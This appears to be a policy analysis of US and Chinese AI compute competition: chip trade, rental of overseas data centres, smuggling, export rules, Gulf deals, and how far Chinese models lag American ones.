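| First half of 2024 | $52.1 billion | $37.1 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $105.6 billion | $70.9 billion |
| July 2024 | $13.2 billion | $10.3 billion |
| July 2025 | $24.3 billion | $9.4 billion |

Imports roughly doubled in both China and the United States in the first half of 2025, so American demand did not prevent a large rise in Chinese purchases. But by July, Chinese imports were 8% lower than a year earlier, while American imports were 84% higher.

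Exports from Taiwan, which makes much of this equipment, shifted toward the United States at about the same time. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, its exports to the United States rose from 8.3% of its GDP to 13.5%, while those to all other countries fell from 14.0% to 9.4%. The total barely changed, as one would expect if American buyers had taken a larger share of a fixed supply. De Soyres and colleagues think some shipments to the United States may have displaced shipments to other buyers, but say other factors may also have contributed.

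Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, at the start of the second quarter. Chinese companies had also bought early in the first quarter, which would have reduced their later purchases. The trade figures cannot separate these effects from any effect of American demand. They also include ordinary computer equipment and end in July 2025, before the 2026 boom.

Some server parts seem to have remained available to China in 2026. *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* (James, 2026) reports that in June Nvidia invited Chinese customers to order its Vera central processors, which run a server's general software, for delivery as early as August. Chinese cloud companies were reportedly testing more than 300 Vera servers overseas. Nvidia would have had little reason to seek Chinese orders if American customers had already taken all the Vera processors it could make.

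There is too little public data on Chinese prices and delivery times to say firmly whether American demand leaves less power equipment for Chinese buyers. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that American buyers are importing much more of this equipment, with Mexico a major source. But SemiAnalysis found that Chinese data-centre projects mostly avoid power constraints. If the American boom has made transformers or cooling equipment scarcer in China, it has not visibly slowed construction there.

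### Chinese parts in American data centres

American data centres also buy Chinese parts. Yam News reports that they depend on China for optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that computers can exchange data through glass fibre. Chinese companies also sell circuit boards and batteries.

Mainland China's direct sales of AI-related goods to the United States are fairly small. The United States imported $379 billion of these goods in 2025, according to Horwich's article on research by the economist Michael Waugh. Waugh used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by their relevance to AI, and counted power, cooling and telecommunications equipment as well as computers. Mainland China's share of these imports has fallen since 2023 to below 10%, less than Vietnam's or Thailand's, so its sales were no more than about $38 billion.

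Some of this income is unrelated to the boom. Total AI-related imports were 73% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Assuming China's share was 10% in 2025, its sales grew only if its 2023 share was below about 17%. Chinese goods also faced an extra 20% tariff, which gave American buyers a reason to buy from other countries.

American demand for computer hardware brings China very little direct income. Exports of servers, graphics cards and related parts from China and Hong Kong to the United States were about 0.03% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, or roughly $1.4 billion, according to Federal Reserve data. That figure excludes transceivers and batteries.

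Both measures exclude Chinese parts that reach American data centres through other countries. A circuit board that goes into a server in Mexico counts as part of a Mexican export, and a transceiver from a Chinese-owned factory in Thailand would count as a Thai export. The full gain to Chinese suppliers could therefore be much larger than the direct figures, and trade data alone cannot measure it.

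For these parts, the benefit to China probably outweighs any harm from competition with American buyers. Chinese factories make them, and American orders help pay for expansion that can later serve customers in China. Transceivers are especially useful to Huawei, because it compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

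## Can China get compute in other countries?

Chinese companies rent roughly a fifth of their AI compute from data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia and mostly on American chips. Smuggling has probably added several hundred thousand H100 equivalents (H100e) inside China. A US rule of November 2026 could end much of the renting. American investment abroad has done far less to shut Chinese companies out, and some of it paid for data centres they use.

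### Renting in Southeast Asia

Renting lets a Chinese company use chips it is not allowed to buy. Engineers in Beijing can, for example, use chips in Malaysia over the internet. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether selling the chips' computing time counted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top importers of AI chips.

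ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei will produce in all of 2026. These shares are rough. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips were over a third of all Chinese compute, but it lowered the figure after building a new model.

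The Institute for Progress estimated a similar share, 24% by the end of 2026, with about three-quarters of the rented compute in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Before the new rule, the institute expected rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

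About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, which runs two of them, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer with a "leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the remaining compute is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

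So American money has helped pay for data centers used for Chinese AI. Oracle is also a Stargate founder, yet it reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years. It cancelled the lease in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concern.

### Chinese companies' own sites abroad

Chinese companies also run their own data centres abroad. Alibaba's cloud business has six in Malaysia. In May 2025, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for chip sales worldwide. For about a year afterwards, it was unclear whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad during that time, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

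On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such subsidiaries do need a licence. A spokesperson said the requirement had existed since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The guidance let data centres keep using chips they had already installed.

ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have provided about 1.1 million H100e, nearly doubling the compute that Chinese companies use abroad. The two companies presumably expected to be able to pay for the chips, so they lacked licences rather than capital.

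### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November brought most of this renting under export controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. China's rented frontier compute is about 1,600 times that. Garcia Herrero concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

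The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre needs a licence if it later starts renting them to Chinese companies, even through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Separately, exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. That exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five countries, regardless of how much either can spend.

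Lawyers may contest the rule. BIS says its 2023 restrictions already covered rentals, which contradicts its earlier advice. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

The rule has gaps. Compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that picks the next video, needs no licence. McGuire warned that this exception could become an enormous loophole if read broadly. Chinese companies can also still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. If they did so on a large scale, the American buildout would directly supply China with compute.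 ChinaTalk expects officials to close that gap but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, partly because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned days earlier amid a scandal over diverted chips.

Even so, the rule had effects within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving Chinese companies ran into delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. In this case, an export rule made capital scarcer for Chinese AI, rather than lenders choosing US projects instead.

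In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of frontier compute by a little over a month, measured at the end of 2028. Stopping half of the renting would delay them by between five and six months.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By its figures, China had obtained the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third (19% to 57%) of the compute inside the country, which excludes compute rented abroad.

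Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from allegations in indictments and news investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second uses journalists' reports on the grey market inside China. It multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers get through other channels.

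| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cases of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first method depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators uncover about a quarter of the trade. If they uncovered only a tenth, each detected chip would represent ten smuggled ones. Two alleged smuggling cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and in the Supermicro case prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers to China.

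ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts 23% more chips but 47% more compute, because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The two estimates only modestly confirm each other, since both draw on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Trade data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records of server trade is consistent with large-scale smuggling. At about $18,000 per H100e, the value Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case, that gap would represent roughly 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of the median estimate. But customs records do not identify the chips, and two countries can record the same shipment differently.

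In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had legally shipped to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The ban causes this premium, and the buyers who pay it are not short of money.

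### American operators abroad

American companies run much of the data-centre capacity outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth a total of $360 billion, and records who operates each one. It uses investment value as a rough measure of compute because few projects publish their number of chips.

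| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran three-quarters by value. The Chinese shares are probably underestimates, because information on Chinese projects is scarce. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so the review misses Stargate and most of the construction in Johor.

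The US government can regulate a foreign data centre through its operator if the operator is American. Under the nationality principle in international law, a state can regulate its own companies even when they act abroad. The US government could therefore order an American operator to check its customers, keep records or refuse service, even in a building that another government paid for. Richardson and colleagues distinguish such a legal claim from actual control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and what the host country permits. In Oracle's case, official concern was apparently enough to end the Tencent lease. DayOne is not an American company, so the US government exerts authority over it through its chips instead.

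The review gives some evidence that American projects keep Chinese ones out. It found investment by American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, by Chinese but not American operators in eight, and by both in only five (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia). But the Chinese operators were concentrated in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, where American companies may never have wanted to build. There could therefore be little overlap because the two groups chose different markets, rather than because one kept the other out.

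Chinese models can also run in American data centres abroad. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that this infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. An Indonesian company, for example, can run a Chinese model with published weights on an American cloud without China supplying the building or the chips.

### The United Arab Emirates

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the strongest case of an American deal displacing Chinese technology. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because the company could not work with both the US and China. By February 2024 it had given up its Chinese investments. Two months later Microsoft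 invested $1.5 billion in G42, under an agreement with security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

Stargate cannot have caused this break, because it did not yet exist. Abu Dhabi set up MGX, which later joined Stargate as an investor, in March 2024 with G42 as a founding partner, and Stargate followed ten months later. The chip rules fit the dates better, since Washington extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE in autumn 2023, shortly before Xiao's announcement. The prospect of a partnership with Microsoft probably helped, but G42 hardly needed Microsoft's $1.5 billion, which is about a thousandth of what Abu Dhabi has promised to invest in the United States.

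China may have lost little funding when G42 cut ties. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had held G42's Chinese shares. Abu Dhabi's state funds have also kept investing in Chinese AI, including in MiniMax's January 2026 share listing. The break therefore hurt Chinese companies more through the loss of a hardware customer and research partner than through the loss of capital.

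In May 2025, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt complex within a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The wider agreement between the American and UAE governments included the matching investment in the United States that Sacks described. It also required that American companies operate data centres on the campus and that the UAE tighten its rules against the diversion of American technology. Abu Dhabi would supply the money, and in return Washington would permit the chip exports.

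The US government approved the chips gradually. In November 2025 it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements, and gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure in OpenAI's plans, G42's allowance would use about 88 megawatts, less than a tenth of the first gigawatt. Buyers must keep meeting US conditions to get chips for the rest.

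Chinese cloud companies have nevertheless stayed in the Gulf. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023. Tencent announced a $150 million investment in Saudi Arabia in February 2025, and Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai that October, five months after the Stargate UAE announcement. These sites are small compared with a 5-gigawatt campus, and they sell mostly ordinary cloud services. The UAE accepted limits on who may use its American chips but did not ban Chinese providers from its market.

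### What moved the host governments

Earlier talks over fighter aircraft suggest that chips gave the US leverage in the UAE that security ties alone did not. Washington had offered to sell the UAE the F-35, one of its most advanced weapons, and wanted the country to remove Huawei from its telephone networks. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, citing costs and limits on its sovereignty, and kept Huawei. Two years later, G42 started removing Chinese hardware to protect its access to American AI chips. The two requests were not equal, however, because a telephone network is more expensive to replace than one company's servers.

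The UAE also had no comparable Chinese supplier. In 2025 Huawei reportedly offered Gulf buyers only a few thousand of its older Ascend chips, and the UAE showed little interest. China's chip shortage at home limits what it can export, which makes the American offer more attractive.

Malaysia responded to the same pressure from Washington without any large American investment deal. In 2025 it began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Its customs officers have since seized more than 100 servers in two operations. After the November 2026 rule, the government told data centres that use advanced chips to follow the American requirements, although The Rakyat Post reported that Malaysia still lacked specific laws against re-exporting the chips.

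Malaysia had reason to keep serving Chinese companies, since they had filled its largest AI data centres and foreign investors, some of them American, had paid for the buildings. Access to chips seems to have been the decisive pressure in both Malaysia and the UAE. Security ties made the UAE a more trusted customer and gave US officials people to negotiate with. American capital mattered least, because the UAE had plenty of its own and Malaysia could attract investment by serving Chinese companies.

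## Has the gap in money and chips held back Chinese AI models?

The gap has probably held Chinese AI models back by months rather than years. The best of them trail the best public American models by about three to seven months, although American companies spend at least five times as much on AI infrastructure, and more than ten times as much by one forecast. So far, scarce compute has more clearly limited how many people can use Chinese models than how good the models are. That could change in 2027, because renting American chips and copying American models both became harder in late 2026.

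### Measuring the lag

Analysts usually measure the lag by looking back in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day a developer published a model's weights with the first day the public could use a closed model (one with secret weights) that scored at least as high. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi in the meantime.

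The result therefore depends on the day of measurement. Counting from the publication of the weights also adds time, since developers may sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online from 16 July but promised the weights by 27 July, according to Willison (2026).

Epoch AI compares the US and China directly with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the cybersecurity scores of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with the earlier scores of closed models.

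| What the test covers | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | Chinese and American | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | 3 months |
| Visual reasoning, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed | about 7 months |
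| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 and closed | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these tests measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, not how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The two lags are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a strong closed model from China would make the Chinese lag shorter than the open-weight lag.

It is unclear whether the lag was shrinking before the latest restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one general index and got a lag of zero on 3 December, the day Raschka measured 93. Dborin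 distrusted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

### What the lag leaves out

Models that lag only briefly on average can still lag by a long time on the hardest tasks. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. That ratio is probably why Hindustan Times called K3 "95% as clever" as Fable 5.

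*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking ability between K3 and the best closed models. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never used a flaw to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so with about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would have seen a smaller difference.

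In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with K3, which rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks ten weeks later. But K3 was much weaker at cyber attacks than on general tests, so its release does not refute his claim.

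Public comparisons also miss unreleased models. On 4 December Anthropic published charts that include internal models from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, which would offset some of that advantage. Anthropic puts its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months, according to Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026). The company knows its own private results, but it has just listed on the stock market and benefits from looking far ahead.

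When progress speeds up, the same lag in months also becomes a larger gap in capability. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If so, a three-month lag now is as large a gap in capability as a six-month lag was then. The lag could also shorten without any improvement in China, because Anthropic has added six weeks of safety work to the development of each new model, at least until January.

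### Why a large compute gap costs only months

A company with few chips can reach a given level later, once better methods have made that level cheaper. Its effective compute is its computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If every company's effective compute grows at the same rate, then:

**lag = time for effective compute to double × log₂(gap in effective compute)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings the follower needs. If effective compute doubled every three months (an invented rate), a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 3.3 doublings, or ten months, to reach the leader's present level. If the follower could triple its effective compute by learning from the leader's models, the lag would fall to about five months.

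Extra spending therefore extends a lead slowly. If the American buildout widened a tenfold gap to twentyfold, Chinese models would fall another three months behind. They would continue to fall further behind only if the gap kept widening.

In Epoch AI's data, some models score similarly despite large differences in training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about 4.2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations in training and scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, used roughly 16 times as many operations and scored 150. xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as many as Kimi and scored 147. Epoch AI labels both American compute figures speculative, and xAI probably used its compute inefficiently.

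Methods also matter a great deal within American companies. In the post that accompanied Anthropic's charts, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared models' scores with their loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, though it also takes compute.

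Kaplan added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that these counts include reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said "most" and not "all".

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent nearly 40 times that much compute abroad, so a large Chinese developer could carry out one such run. The resulting model would probably be weaker than Anthropic's, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

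Developers need compute for more than the final training run. Most of the compute that AI developers buy for research goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Developers also need compute to run finished models for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably need far more of it than China's leading developers, because they earn about ten times as much from AI. The chips used to serve customers count towards the American total but don't directly improve the next model.

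### Published research and distillation

A compute-saving method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, but published research often helps both. For example, Moonshot described in a paper a change to its models' design that gave the same performance with 20% less training compute. At the hypothetical rate above, that is worth about a month, but American companies can read the same paper.

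Followers save money and compute because the leader has already shown what works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But they still had to work out the details and train the models while OpenAI worked on newer ones.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, more clearly helps developers that are behind. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiments that Epoch AI reviewed, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 73% on a mathematics competition and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%, compared with 80% for R1 itself, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough for such training, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Epoch AI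 tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

Chinese developers appear to use distillation widely. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits changes to the model's design. *Kimi K3*, in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, likewise attributes the model to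 steady work on data, algorithms and tools. Distillation and Moonshot's own work could both have contributed.

American spending on models therefore helps Chinese developers to the extent that they can copy the results. By November 2026, copying had become harder. One person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that better safeguards had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another source said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's were getting harder to use.

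### Controls on exporting models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department began to control some models directly. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski). Anthropic has since released newer models to the public, including Fable 5.2.

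The directive changed little for ordinary Chinese users, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not officially offer their chatbots in China anyway. It mattered more for unofficial access, which distillation depends on. Withdrawing a model from everyone prevents developers from distilling it, but once the model is back on sale, a licence rule works only if the seller can tell who is behind each account. Anthropic already had trouble doing this when it tried to keep distillers out. There is no public evidence that the June withdrawal delayed a particular Chinese model. Moonshot announced K3 the following month, when most of its training must already have been over.

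The controls may also have won Chinese developers some customers. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access to advanced American models were encouraging companies to adopt Chinese open models. Businesses can run open models on their own computers, which gives those that have suddenly lost access to a model good reason to want one.

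### Where compute runs short

The clearest signs of scarcity are the delays and limits that users face. In August 2026, Hindustan Times reported ten-hour waits for some ByteDance videos, rationing at Zhipu and Alibaba, and a waiting list for Kimi K3.

K3's low price explains part of the waiting list. It cost 70% less to use than Fable 5, and a higher price would have shortened the list. The saving was smaller compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison noted that Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol. American companies also run short of chips, so a waiting list alone does not prove that China is worse off. But Moonshot could not solve its shortage just by spending more, because the chips it wanted most were under export controls.

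Customers outside China can avoid the queue by running K3's published weights on another provider's computers, so the shortage limits Moonshot's income more than it limits how widely K3 is used.

People inside the Chinese companies also describe a growing problem for research. Moonshot trains its models on rented computers and prefers foreign suppliers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could extend the usual six months between major releases to twelve or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The new rule on rented chips could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for November, into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, a model a quarter of the size, and said a new design let it match models of two to three trillion parameters.

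These accounts come from unnamed people, and a Chinese developer has reasons to blame Washington for a late product. But executives have said similar things publicly. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and Tencent's president expected the rental rule to affect his company's training schedule.

Money does not seem to be Moonshot's main problem. In November it reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, even though it had raised about $2 billion in a single funding round that year.

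### Will the lag grow?

This evidence could mean that compute matters little to Chinese progress. Chinese models stayed within months of American ones through four years of export controls and a huge American buildout. Better methods account for much of the recent improvement even at Anthropic, and scarce compute has pushed Chinese researchers to economise. Beijing may not need the very best models either. Hindustan Times says the Communist Party aims more to spread AI through the economy than to build ever cleverer systems, and that fewer than ten Chinese companies are known to be working towards human-level AI.

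The other reading is that the effects of limited compute build up, because a developer with fewer chips tests fewer ideas and serves fewer paying users, which leaves it less money for the next model. AI's growing role in research could strengthen this effect, since the companies with the most compute can run the most AI systems as researchers. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of recent progress to better algorithms but still considers compute an important basis for AI research.

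The second reading looks stronger for 2027. Chinese developers kept up partly by renting American chips and distilling American models, but they were losing access to both by late 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the gap to widen in the near term, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He thinks safeguards against distillation will slow updates to existing models first, while limits on rented compute will mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could reach nine months.

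Tom's Hardware also reports scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index, an 18-point gap, compared with three points between Fable 5 and K3 in July. Most of that increase may come from changes that Artificial Analysis made to its tests in between. On the fixed scale that Raschka used, the December scores were 368 and 337.

Kimi K4 will be a useful test. At Moonshot's usual pace, it would appear around January 2027. If it appears then and trails the best public American model by only about three months, compute matters less than Moonshot's staff fear. A release in mid-2027 with a lag of nine months or more would support the second reading.

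Chan's preferred benchmark is the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. A strong model from such a run would show that China can keep up without American hardware. If Chinese developers also kept improving as fast without distilling American models, it would be hard to argue that they depend on those models.

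None of these observations would show that American spending caused a longer lag. A delay to K4 would result from the rule on rented chips, which would have the same effect even if American companies built nothing more. Spending would be the better explanation if the lag grew while American developers used much more compute and China's access to chips and American models stayed the same.

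## What could make the strategy fail?

The plan to outbuild China is most vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence. American companies now borrow much of the money, so new projects could stop quickly, although existing data centres would keep running. Power shortages and local opposition will probably delay construction rather than end it. Beijing has responded more clearly to US export controls than to US spending, and its strongest response is to withhold minerals.

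### Where the money comes from

The largest American technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly with cash from their other businesses. By mid-2026 their capital spending had risen to nearly match that cash, and they were borrowing heavily to keep building. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a January 2026 Bank for International Settlements bulletin on this change, with the phrase "from cash flows to debt" in its title.

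Leases keep part of this debt out of technology companies' accounts. A developer borrows to build a data centre, records the loan in its own accounts, and repays it with the technology company's rent. Analysts at Morgan Stanley said such arrangements make it harder for investors to tell how much a company could end up owing, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026).

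AI developers have weaker finances than the hyperscalers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most leading developers have more debt relative to their income than would be acceptable in most other industries. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders want a stronger company to guarantee its commitments, as The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* explains.

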